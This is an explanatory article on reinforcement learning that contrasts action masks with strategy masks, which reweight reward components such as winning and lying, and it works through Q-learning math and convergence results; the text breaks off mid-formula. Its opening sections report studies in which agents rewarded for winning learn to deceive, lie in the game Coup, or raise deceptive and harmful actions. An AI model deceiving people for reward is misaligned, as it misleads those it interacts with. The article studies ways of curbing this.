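# Strategy masks and action masks in reinforcement learning: steering an agent by weighting its reward components or restricting its actions

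## Background: policies, rewards, values and what a mask acts on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make the decisions that bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each decision, under a rule that a designer has chosen. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play games, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. A mask is a set of numbers that changes how an agent chooses. The most common kind, the action mask, prevents the agent from taking certain actions. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) introduced a newer kind, the strategy mask, which leaves every action available and changes how much each kind of reward counts when the agent compares actions.

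Masks are relevant to safety because designers tend to reward a result, such as winning, without specifying how the agent should achieve it. If deceiving an opponent raises the chance of winning, an agent rewarded only for wins can learn to deceive. Keane and colleagues studied this in Coup, a card game in which players hold hidden cards and may claim to hold others. They also note that when an AI system acts against correct information, an observer may be unable to tell an honest mistake from dishonesty that benefits the system.

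There is decent evidence that the problem is real. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to score points in text-based adventure games whose scenes are labelled for unethical conduct, then examined them on ten games. The trained agents averaged about 30 points, against 12 for an agent that picked actions at random. With the random agent's count for each harm set at 100, the trained agents' counts were 142 for deception and 162 for killing. A random agent is an unusual baseline for ethics, but it shows roughly how much harm occurs in these games when an agent has no goal, and training for points raised every listed harm above that level.

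Language models show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, though some increases were small in absolute terms. In one model, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The models were trained to imitate winning messages, which differs from the procedures described below. The study therefore supports the general worry about rewarding success alone but provides little evidence about masks.

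The obvious remedy is to change the reward and retrain the agent, but retraining is slow and expensive, as Mujtaba and colleagues stress. Even their text games needed several hours of training for each agent and game. If the new agent still lies, or no longer wins, the designer has to retrain it again. Masks are appealing largely because a user can alter some of them after training without changing the learned network.

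### States, rewards and Q-values

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In Coup, the full state includes every player's cards and coins. No player sees all of that, so the agent works from its own cards and the history of play.

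A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may pick a single action or give each action a probability. The agent's goal is a policy that earns as much reward as possible over an episode, which is a whole run of decisions, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, γ, sets how much less. In an example from Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. With γ at 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

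The central quantity is the Q-value. It is the expected discounted future reward from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. If *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *s′* the next state, *p* the probability of reaching it, *r* the reward and π the policy, then

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a,s)\Big[r(s',a,s)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_\pi(s',a')\Big].$$

The formula is recursive. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy will do next, averaged over the states that might follow. The subscript π is there because the Q-values change when the policy changes, even if the game and its rewards stay the same.

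An invented example shows how lying can affect Q-values. Suppose a player can bluff or play honestly, the only reward is 10 for winning, and γ is 0.9. Three times in four, a bluff leads to a position worth 8. Otherwise an opponent calls it, and the player lands in a position worth 2. The average is 6.5, so the Q-value of bluffing is 0.9 × 6.5, or 5.85. Honest play always leads to a position worth 6, so its Q-value is 5.4. Bluffing has the higher Q-value, but nobody could tell from 5.85 alone that a lie produced it. Keane and colleagues criticize ordinary Q-values because a single number doesn't show what each source of reward contributed, so a user has nothing to adjust.

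### Two ways of choosing an action

In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the Q-value of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. After every step it computes a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target. If the old estimate is 5.0, the reward is 0, the best next action is worth 6 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then the target is 5.4, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 5.04. During training the agent usually follows an ε-greedy rule, picking an action at random with a small probability ε, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate it would never find out whether another was better. With four actions and ε at 0.1, the action with the highest estimate has a probability of 0.925 and each of the others has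 0.025.

A table of estimates does not work when the states are images or long histories, because the agent will almost never meet the same state twice. The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that generalises from one state to another. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fed such a network the last four frames of an Atari game. The network had one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so one pass through it produced all the Q-values for the current state. The agent still chose the action with the largest value. The method beat all earlier approaches on six of seven games. Keane and colleagues built their agents for Coup on this family of algorithms.

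Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly and need not rank actions by Q-value. A network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions that all score 1.0, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, the gradient is +0.75 for the first score and −0.25 for each of the others. A training step in that direction makes the first action more likely. Since an exponential is never zero, a softmax alone can make an action rare but never rule it out completely.

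The ε-greedy and softmax rules respond very differently to small changes in value, as a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning* shows. If two actions have estimated rewards of 4.90 and 5.10, an ε-greedy rule with ε at 0.1 chooses the better one with probability 0.95, just as it would if the estimates were 1 and 9. Softmax chooses the better action with probability 0.55 when the estimates are 4.90 and 5.10, and practically 1 when they are 1 and 9. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action can therefore switch from always bluffing to never bluffing when a slight reweighting changes which action has the highest value, whereas softmax probabilities shift gradually.

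### What the word "mask" covers

An action mask has one entry for each action and applies in one state. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, define it as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every pair of state and action. A 1 keeps the action available and a 0 removes it. Masks of this kind began more as a convenience than as a safeguard. Graphics processors work fastest when every state has the same list of actions, but in most games the actions that make sense vary from state to state. The usual solution is to keep one long list and mask the actions that don't apply in the current state. Huang and Ontañón cite a list of 1,837,080 actions for the video game Dota 2, most of them invalid at any given moment.

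Whoever defines the mask decides which actions are invalid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as valid when its preconditions hold and it is safe. Descending a staircase is invalid where there is no staircase, and stepping into lava is invalid because it is unsafe. This definition lets a mask enforce prohibitions as well as the rules of the game. A valid action may still be a poor one, which the agent has to learn. A designer can write the mask by hand or train a model to predict it.

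An action mask is separate from the network's learned scores, so a user can add a prohibition after training and it takes effect immediately. Removing a mask that was used during training is riskier. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask to gather resources in a small strategy game, and when they tested the agents without it on the largest map, the average return dropped from 40 to about 17. Zabounidis and colleagues give the plausible explanation that a network trained with a mask doesn't learn to distinguish invalid actions from valid ones.

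A soft action mask lowers an action's probability but still allows the agent to choose it. The distinction between "hard" and "soft" action masks goes back at least to *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020). In that paper, the agent with the hard mask reached high rewards quickly, but training collapsed after about 1.5 million steps, when the network had put all its probability on an invalid action and the mask left no action available.

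One formula covers both kinds of mask. In *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), each action has a mask value *m*, and the algorithm adds the logarithm of *m* to the action's score before the softmax. An *m* of 1 leaves the score unchanged, and as *m* approaches 0, so does the action's probability. The paper uses only those two settings, but the formula also works for values in between. With four equally likely actions, an *m* of 0.5 on one of them lowers its probability from 0.25 to about 0.14.

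A mask can also be made soft in other ways. Mujtaba and colleagues mix the trained agent's action probabilities with those of a classifier that disfavours unethical actions, and a user sets the proportions while the agent is in use. *VAM* (2026), a study of chess, softens the mask through the reward. A move outside the mask ends the run and incurs a fixed penalty. A finite penalty discourages such moves, but the best policy avoids them altogether only as the penalty approaches infinity.

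The strategy mask, the "weighted" mask of the 2025 paper, weights kinds of reward rather than actions. The designer first splits the reward by source into reward components, which in the Coup experiments were winning, challenging, lying and baiting. For each component, the agent estimates a component value, which is the Q-value computed for that component alone. The mask is a vector with one weight per component, and the agent uses these weights to sum the component values before it picks an action. In its original form, the vector is the same in every state.

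A strategy mask weights reward components and does not restrict actions, although Zabounidis and colleagues discuss the strategy-masking paper under the heading of constrained and structured action spaces, beside methods that do restrict what an agent may do. The difference matters in the card game Coup, where a player who claims the Duke card may take three coins. The claim is honest if the player holds the Duke and a lie otherwise, but the action is the same. An action mask against lying would have to allow that action in some states and block it in others. A strategy mask needs only one weight on lying, because the component values already differ between those states.

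The drawback of this economy is that a strategy mask cannot strictly forbid anything. In the invented bluff, the winning values were 5.85 for bluffing and 5.4 for honest play. Suppose the values for lying are 0.8 for bluffing and 0.1 for honest play, since even an honest move may lead to lies later. With a weight of 1 on winning and −1 on lying, the totals are 5.05 and 5.3, and the agent plays honestly. With a weight of −0.5 on lying, they are 5.45 and 5.35, and it bluffs. Even at −1, it would bluff if the winning value of the bluff were 7. A negative weight penalizes lying, but the agent will still lie if it stands to gain enough. In Coup, Keane and colleagues found that negative weights brought lying down to "near zero", which is about what one should expect from a penalty that discourages lying without forbidding it.

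Strategy masks also work only with agents that choose actions by comparing Q-values, and their inventors say it is unclear how to extend them to policy-based methods. Action masks work with both value-based and policy-based agents.

| Object | What it acts on | Can it forbid an action outright? | Can a user change it after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask | The actions available in one state, with a 0 or 1 for each | Yes | Yes, but an agent trained with a mask may do badly without one |
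| Soft action mask | The probabilities of the actions in one state | No, except in the limit where it becomes an action mask | Yes, if it applies when the agent chooses; a penalty in the training reward requires retraining |
| Strategy mask | The component values, with one weight per reward component, the same in every state | No | Yes, but the component values still reflect the policy followed in training |

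## Giving each reward component its own value and weight

Strategy masking begins with the reward. After each decision the agent receives a list of numbers, one for each reward component, where an ordinary agent would receive a single total. With *K* components, the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′* is the vector

$$\vec r(s',a,s)=\langle r_1(s',a,s),\ldots,r_K(s',a,s)\rangle .$$

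In some tasks, the reward is already a sum of separate components. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, the components are a landing bonus, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and some smaller terms for flying steadily towards the pad. The designer only has to stop the program from adding them together. The rules of Coup do not reward lying itself, so Keane and colleagues added a reward of 1 for each lie that succeeds. With a weight of 0, a component like this has no effect on the agent's choices, but it lets the designer estimate how much of the behaviour to expect.

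### From component values to a choice

A component value is a Q-value that counts only one kind of reward. If $r_{k,t}$ is the reward that component *k* brings *t* steps from now, then

$$Q^{(k)}_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[\,r_{k,0}+\gamma\,r_{k,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{k,2}+\cdots\;\big|\;s,a\,\big].$$

The policy π is the same for every component. The component value for lying is therefore the reward for lying that the agent will collect on average if it takes action *a* and then follows π, which may be a policy trained only to win. This can be less than the most reward that an agent could collect by lying.

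Averages add up, so if the overall reward is a weighted sum of the components, the overall Q-value is the same weighted sum of the component values. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove this and point out that it is less restrictive than it looks, because each component can itself be a complicated function of the state. The strategy mask *m* is the vector of weights, and the agent chooses the action

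$$a^*_{\vec m}(s)=\arg\max_a\;\vec Q(s,a)\cdot\vec m,\qquad \vec Q(s,a)\cdot\vec m=\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\,Q^{(k)}(s,a).$$

The dot product multiplies each component value by its weight and adds the results. A weight of 1 counts a component in full, a weight of 0 drops it from the comparison, and a negative weight turns it into a penalty. Standard reward decomposition is the special case in which every weight is 1.

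An invented example with two components, Win and Lie, shows how the weights work. The weight on Win is always 1. In state A, the honest move has component values of (4, 0) and the lie has (5, 1). In state B, the honest move has the same values, but the lie has (9, 1), perhaps because the game is nearly over and a successful lie would decide it.

| Weight on Lie | Totals in A (honest, lie) | Choice in A | Totals in B (honest, lie) | Choice in B |
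|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 5 | Lie | 4, 9 | Lie |
| −2 | 4, 3 | Honest | 4, 7 | Lie |
| −6 | 4, −1 | Honest | 4, 3 | Honest |

In the first row, a weight of 0 on Lie removes the separate reward for lying, but the agent still lies in both states because lying also helps it win. That benefit is part of the Win value, which the weight on Lie does not change.

The agent stops lying when the weight on Lie is negative enough to cancel the lie's advantage on Win. In state A, the lie scores 1 higher than the honest action on Win and 1 higher on Lie, so the break-even weight is −1, and the agent plays honestly at any lower weight. In state B, the lie scores 5 higher on Win and again 1 higher on Lie, so the break-even weight is −5. A weight of −2 therefore stops the lie in A but not in B. In general, the break-even weight is minus the difference in Win divided by the difference in Lie.

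As in the earlier bluffing example, a negative weight only penalizes lying. The agent will still lie in the states with the most at stake, where the gain outweighs the penalty, and those are probably the states where the user least wants to be lied to.

Subtracting the honest move's component values from the lie's gives (1, 1) in state A and (5, 1) in state B. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues called such a vector a reward difference explanation. It shows why an agent prefers one action to another, so a designer can see which weights to look at. When they applied it to trained Lunar Lander agents, they were surprised to find that the terms for low speed and closeness to the pad governed nearly all decisions, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

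A reward component affects the agent's choice only if its value differs between actions. If every move in a state had a Lie value of 50, no weight on Lie would change the choice in that state. MacGlashan and colleagues use the same principle to measure a component's "influence", which is how far the preferred action would shift without that component. A component whose value is large but nearly the same for every action has almost no influence.

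### Three ways to learn the component values

Keane and colleagues give three update rules, all adapted from standard algorithms. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent moves its old estimates a fraction α of the way towards a target, but both are now vectors:

$$\vec Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\vec Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\vec r(s',a,s)+\gamma\,\vec V(s')\big].$$

Here *V* is the agent's current estimate of what the next state is worth, component by component. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. The rules differ only in *V*:

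$$\begin{aligned}
\text{masked SARSA:}\quad & \vec V(s')=\vec Q(s',a'),\quad a'\sim\pi_{\vec m}(\cdot\mid s')\\
\text{masked expected SARSA:}\quad & \vec V(s')=\sum_{a'}\pi_{\vec m}(a'\mid s')\,\vec Q(s',a')\\
\text{masked Q-learning:}\quad & \vec V(s')=\vec Q\big(s',a^*_{\vec m}(s')\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The policy with the subscript *m* is the ε-greedy rule applied to the masked totals. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the next action the agent samples, even if it was chosen at random to explore. Expected SARSA averages over all the actions the agent might sample, and Q-learning uses the action with the highest masked total.

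Suppose the agent has just lied successfully, received a reward of (0, 1) and arrived in state A. Let γ be 0.9, ε be 0.1 and the mask be (1, 0). The lie has the higher total in A, so the target in masked Q-learning is (0, 1) + 0.9 × (5, 1), or (4.5, 1.9). Masked SARSA usually produces the same target, but one time in twenty the agent samples the honest move and the target is (3.6, 1). Masked expected SARSA gives the probability-weighted average of the two targets, (4.455, 1.855).

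If the training mask is instead (1, −2), the honest move has the higher total in A, and the target in masked Q-learning becomes (3.6, 1). The Win part falls from 4.5 to 3.6, even though the weight on Win is the same, because the target is now calculated for honest play in the next state. Keane and colleagues intend this, since it lets an agent trained with a penalty on lying plan around its own future honesty. However, it also makes the component values depend on the training mask, which matters when a user changes the weights after training.

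Juozapaitis and colleagues object to SARSA for a related reason. Engineers usually switch off random exploration after training, so SARSA's values describe a policy that the agent no longer follows. Lowering ε during training doesn't solve this, because the agent needs to try actions it doesn't prefer to value them accurately. Strategy masks also require accurate values for these actions, because a new mask can promote an action that the agent used to avoid. The error may be small in practice. On a simple grid world, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their SARSA and Q-learning variants both learned component values very close to the true ones.

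### Why every component needs the same next action

In all three rules, every component bootstraps from the same next action, or from the same probabilities over next actions. Running ordinary Q-learning separately for each component would instead base the Win estimates on the next action that is best for winning, and the Lie estimates on the one that is best for collecting rewards for lying.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made up of subagents, each with its own reward, and an arbitrator that adds up the subagents' Q-values and takes the action with the largest sum. The agent as a whole reaches an optimal policy if each subagent learns with SARSA, but a suboptimal one if each runs Q-learning independently.

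Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. An agent stands between two goals. Reaching either goal ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, and each goal's reward belongs to a separate component. The agent can also stay where it is and earn nothing. If γ is 0.9, each component values staying at 0.9, because its value assumes that the agent will go to that component's goal on the next step. The two values for staying add up to 1.8, whereas going to either goal is worth 1, so the agent stays. It then faces the same choice at every step and stays forever.

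Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. With equal rewards, the agent gets stuck whenever γ is above 0.5, and adding randomness to the system doesn't free it. If the two components must use the same next action, staying has a total value of only 0.9, so the agent goes straight to a goal.

The underlying problem is an inequality. For weights that are not negative,

$$\sum_k m_k\max_{a'}Q^{(k)}(s',a')\;\ge\;\max_{a'}\sum_k m_k\,Q^{(k)}(s',a').$$

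On the left side, each component picks its own action, and the right side is what a single agent can get. The two differ in states where the components disagree about the best action, so the agent overrates exactly those states. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot occur if, for every component, no action is worse than losing a turn. They think some scheduling problems meet this condition, but navigation does not, since walking away from a goal is worse than standing still.

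Negative weights can reverse the error, making the estimate too low. In state A with the mask (1, −2), the agent will play honestly and the state is worth 4. If each component's value is calculated using the action that maximizes that component, both values are based on the lie, and the total is 5 − 2 = 3. The agent would then tend to avoid state A because of a lie it would never tell. A user who wanted to discourage lying would also discourage some honest plans.

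van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, knew that separate maximisation gives up optimality and used it anyway. Their aim was faster learning. If each component depends on only a few features of the state, its values are easier for a network to learn than the values of the whole task, and a policy can be good without being optimal. They tested the idea on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent collects five pieces of fruit from ten possible places, with one component per place. The agent learned clearly better than a DQN with the same network. A version for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man scored above human level.

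These results support separate maximisation less than they seem to. In the fruit task, the best version instead bootstrapped each component from a policy that moves at random. Using the same policy for every component keeps their sum consistent, but the random moves make the agent short-sighted. Laroche and colleagues, an overlapping team, also compared the methods on a simplified Ms. Pac-Man. Separate maximisation became very unstable once they added noise, while components that shared the agent's actual next action reached similar scores and coped with the noise.

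Van Seijen and colleagues needed only a good ranking of the actions. A strategy mask needs more, because a user reads the component values and reweights them. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how misleading these values can be when each component is maximised separately. In their grid world, the agent reached the square directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. As in the example of the two goals, the component values assumed incompatible futures. The treasure component's value assumed that the agent would take the treasure next, while the gold component's value assumed that it would go back for some gold, which is impossible after taking the treasure because that ends the episode. In Lunar Lander, an agent trained in the same way preferred to crash, and its component values showed that crashing avoided the penalty for using fuel and other penalties.

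### What the convergence theorem covers

Keane and colleagues prove that, in masked Q-learning with estimates kept in a table, the masked total *Q*·*m* converges with probability one to the optimal Q-value. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and bounded rewards and weights. For every state and action, the learning rates must also add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy this. They stay large enough to correct any initial error and shrink fast enough for noise to average out, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

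A few lines of algebra show why. Fix *m* and take the dot product of both sides of the masked Q-learning update with it:

$$\vec Q(s,a)\cdot\vec m\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\vec Q(s,a)\cdot\vec m+\alpha\big[\vec r\cdot\vec m+\gamma\,\vec Q\big(s',a^*_{\vec m}(s')\big)\cdot\vec m\big].$$

By definition, the chosen next action has the highest masked total, so the last term is a maximum. Writing *q* for *Q*·*m* and ρ for *r*·*m* gives

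$$q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\rho+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')\big].$$

This is ordinary Q-learning on the reward *r*·*m*, and mathematicians have known since the 1990s that Q-learning converges. Keane and colleagues prove it in the standard way, by showing that applying the averaged update to two different sets of estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, so every starting point leads to the same answer.

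Laroche and colleagues had already proved this identity in 2017 for components that all have access to the full state. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to algorithms that also transform the values, for example by taking logarithms.

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that the policy is optimal for the weighted reward *r*·*m*. If the mask puts a large positive weight on lying, the agent will learn to lie well. The identity also implies that, as long as the mask stays fixed, a table-based agent would learn the same policy from ordinary Q-learning on the weighted sum of the rewards. The only benefit of strategy masking is then having the separate component values afterwards. Keane and colleagues accept this point, noting that their method is distinct from a smaller reward decomposition when the deployment mask differs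 from the training mask.

The theorem also does not apply to the Coup agents, which use neural networks, cannot see their opponents' cards, and face opponents that change during training.

### Components with a weight of 0

Keane and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves nothing about components with a weight of 0. If the mask is (1, 0), the reward *r*·*m* excludes the lying component, so the convergence of the total is no evidence that the Lie estimates are right. This is a problem because a user would want to rely on those estimates later.

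In the tabular case there is an argument that fills most of the gap. The Lie estimates play no part in choosing actions, so the masked totals converge as before. Suppose that in every state one action is strictly the best, and call the smallest lead of a best action over a runner-up *g*. Once every masked total is within *g*/2 of its true value, the agent ranks the best action first in every state, and its greedy policy π* never changes again. From then on, the update for Lie is

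$$Q^{(\text{Lie})}(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q^{(\text{Lie})}(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_{\text{Lie}}+\gamma\,Q^{(\text{Lie})}\big(s',\pi^*(s')\big)\big].$$

This formula no longer contains a maximum, so it is the standard rule for evaluating a fixed policy, and it converges to the true component value of lying under π*. An agent trained only to win therefore learns to estimate accurately how much it will lie, even though lying had zero weight in its training.

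Juozapaitis and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for a mask of ones, using an argument with the same two stages. Early in learning, the component updates do not appear to bring different estimates closer together, but after a finite number of updates they do. The second stage does not depend on the size of a component's weight, so the result also holds for a weight of 0.

Ties between actions can keep a component's estimate from settling. For example, in a state C, the honest move might have (Win, Lie) values of (4, 0) and a lie might have (4, 1). Under the mask (1, 0), both moves total 4. As their Win estimates approach 4, chance may keep changing which is slightly higher. An earlier state that leads to C receives a discounted Lie value of 0 when the honest move is ahead and 0.9 when the lie is ahead. The earlier state's Lie estimate may then keep drifting between 0 and 0.9, while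 its Win estimate is unaffected.

A fixed rule for breaking ties helps only when the two estimates are exactly equal, which is rare while the agent is still learning. A very small negative weight on Lie during training would favour the honest move, but the two moves' values would be so close that the policy could take a long time to settle. Juozapaitis and colleagues state their theorem for "the optimal policy", which assumes there is only one.

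Fatemi and Tavakoli remark that a single component's value has no specific meaning, such as an expected return, and that the values become meaningful only when added together. This is too strong for the plain weighted sums used in strategy masking. They correctly reason that no component solves its own equation for optimal values, because the next action is not chosen to be best for that component. The values may also mean very little during learning. But each component can still satisfy the equation for evaluating the shared policy, and once that policy has settled, the component's value is an expected return.

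### From a table to a neural network

A masked DQN has one output for each pair of action and reward component, whereas an ordinary DQN has one per action. With ten actions and four components, the masked network has 40 outputs. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each action's four outputs by the corresponding weights in the mask, adds them up, and applies the ε-greedy rule to the ten totals.

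Training follows the usual DQN procedure. The agent stores each step in a memory, including the full reward vector, and repeatedly draws a random batch from it. A second network, which is an older copy of the first, provides the target:

$$\vec y=\begin{cases}\vec r+\gamma\,\vec Q\big(s',a^*_{\vec m}(s')\mid \mathbf w'\big) & \text{if the episode continues}\\ \vec r & \text{if it has ended,}\end{cases}$$

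where **w**′ stands for the older copy's parameters. The older copy also determines which next action has the highest masked total. The algorithm then adjusts the main network to reduce the squared error, summed over all the components, and copies its parameters to the second network every so often.

The mask affects the choice of the next action but does not appear in the error. A component with a weight of 0 therefore receives as much training as any other, which matters if a user wants to switch it on later. However, the method is no longer exactly equivalent to ordinary Q-learning, because the network has limited capacity and reducing the errors in four separate predictions is a different task from reducing the error in their total. Keane and colleagues found that finer decompositions needed larger networks.

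DeepMind researchers had run into a similar difficulty with game-playing agents that received an added reward for novelty. Keane and colleagues describe one of these agents, Never Give Up, as perhaps the closest in form to their own work. It added a novelty bonus to the game score with a weight β, and learned a family of policies for different values of β. But it learned a single Q-value for each mixture, not a separate one for each reward. Training could be unstable, especially when one reward was much rarer, larger or noisier than the other.

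Its successor is the better comparison. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, used one network for the score and another for the novelty bonus, and added their outputs as

$$Q(s,a)=Q^{\text{score}}(s,a)+\beta\,Q^{\text{novelty}}(s,a).$$

Both networks learn about the policy that is greedy for the weighted sum. Badia and colleagues show that in theory this leads to the same optimal values as learning from the mixed reward directly. In practice, splitting the networks made training more stable. With this and several other changes, Agent57 became the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Its networks receive the index of the current β as an input, so they can learn different component values for each of 32 settings, whereas a strategy-masking agent has one set of component values that the user reweights.

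### Component values in actor-critic methods

Keane and colleagues leave open how strategy masking might extend to policy-based algorithms, but MacGlashan and colleagues had already provided part of an answer in 2022. They showed how to use component values in actor-critic methods, which train two kinds of network. The actor is a policy network that chooses actions, and the critic estimates their Q-values. Training adjusts the actor to favour actions with high estimated values.

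In this method, the critic outputs one value per reward component, and the algorithm trains each output on its own reward. To improve the actor, the algorithm takes the weighted sum of the component values and proceeds as usual. It evaluates all the components under the actor's current policy, so they automatically use the same next action.

MacGlashan and colleagues applied the method to soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that also rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its choices. They treated this bonus as another component. The simple version did clearly worse than the original algorithm, partly because soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component mixed the two critics and made the total too low. Using all the components from the critic with the lower total worked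 better. A second fix addressed conflicts between the components during training. With both changes, the new algorithm slightly outperformed the original across eight control tasks taken together.

The weights can also change during training. When a simulated two-legged robot was learning to walk over obstacles, the penalty for falling dominated its early decisions, and it could get stuck standing still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight on that penalty at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the robot made significantly more progress early on.

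Actor-critic methods can have component values, a weight for each component and even a schedule for the weights, but they don't let a user change the agent's behaviour without further training, which is what makes strategy masks attractive. A value-based agent computes the masked totals each time it acts, so new weights take effect at once. In an actor-critic method, the actor was trained with the old weights and chooses actions without using the critic. New weights would change the critic's total, but the actor's probabilities would stay the same until it was retrained. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the component values describe only the policy the agent has learned, so a designer can't use them to predict what will happen once the policy has adapted to different weights.

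A user could draw several candidate actions from the actor and pick the one with the highest total under the new weights. That would restore some control, but only over actions the actor still proposes. Some policy-based methods improve the policy using the returns the agent received and make little or no use of Q-values. These methods are common in training language models on human feedback, where Keane and colleagues would like to try strategy masking next.

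## Changing the weights after training

After a change of mask, the component values still describe the policy that the agent learned under the training mask. If π is that old policy and *d* is the deployment mask, the agent now compares actions by the total

$$q(s,a)=\vec Q_\pi(s,a)\cdot\vec d .$$

This is the value, under the new weights, of taking action *a* now and following the old policy from the next step on. But the agent will use the new weights at the next step too, so its totals are based on a policy it won't follow.

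A small example without discounting shows the effect. At the start, Left ends the game with component values (Win, Lie) of (3, 0). Right leads to a second choice between a lie worth (5, 1) and an honest move worth (4, 0). An agent trained with the mask (1, 0) learns to go right and then lie, so it stores (5, 1) as the value of Right.

| Situation | Action | Stored values (Win, Lie) | Total under (1, 0) | Total under (1, −3) |
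|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Start | Right | (5, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| Second choice | Lie | (5, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| Second choice | Honest | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |

If a user changes the mask to (1, −3), the agent goes left and scores 3, which is better than the 2 that the old policy would score under these weights. The best policy is to go right and then play honestly, which scores 4. The agent would have played honestly after going right, but it goes left because the stored value of Right is based on lying afterward.

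### Why the new policy is at least as good as the old one

The policy improvement theorem, which the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957, explains the improvement in the example. If the component values are exact and the environment stays fixed, choosing the action with the highest new total in every state is at least as good, under the new weights, as following the old policy.

To prove it, let π′ be the policy that always takes the action with the highest *q*, and let *V*₀(*s*) be the value of following the old policy from state *s* under the new weights. *V*₀(*s*) is an average of *q*(*s*, *a*) over the actions the old policy might take, and an average can't exceed the maximum, so

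$$q(s,\pi'(s))=\max_a q(s,a)\;\ge\;V_0(s).$$

Using π′ for one step and then returning to the old policy is therefore never worse than using the old policy throughout. Now let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the value of using π′ for *k* steps before returning to the old policy. The plans behind *V*ₖ and *V*ₖ₊₁ are identical for the first *k* steps. At the next state, one plan returns to the old policy and the other uses π′ once more, which the inequality shows is at least as good. Hence

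$$V_0(s)\le V_1(s)\le V_2(s)\le\cdots\le V_{\pi'}(s).$$

The sequence approaches the value of using π′ forever, because discounting makes the rewards after step *k* negligible as *k* grows. Discounting isn't needed in a game that always ends.

The proof does not require the old policy to have been a good one, and the new weights can be negative. If the old policy was the best possible for winning, there is a further consequence. Let *W* and *L* be its component values for winning and lying from some state, let *W*′ and *L*′ be those of the new policy, and let the new weight on Lie be −*c*. The theorem gives *W*′ − *cL*′ ≥ *W* − *cL*. Since the old policy was the best for winning, *W*′ ≤ *W*. Together these give

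$$0\;\le\;W-W'\;\le\;c\,(L-L').$$

So the new policy cannot earn more from lying than the old one, and its loss on Win is at most *c* times the reduction in lying. In the example it loses 2 on Win, which is within the limit of 3. The result covers only what the Lie component measures, which in Coup is successful lies. An agent could therefore satisfy the inequality and still attempt more lies that fail.

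Changing the weights performs only one round of improvement, so the theorem does not guarantee the best policy. A second round would require further training to estimate the component values of the new policy. In the example, Right would then have the value (4, 0), and the agent would go right and play honestly. When MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence, they would ideally compare the best policies with and without it, but to save computation they also compare the results of a single round of improvement.

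There is a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best policy. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that, for exact values and one old policy that was optimal for its training mask *m*, becomes

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\;r_{\max}\,\lVert \vec d-\vec m\rVert ,$$

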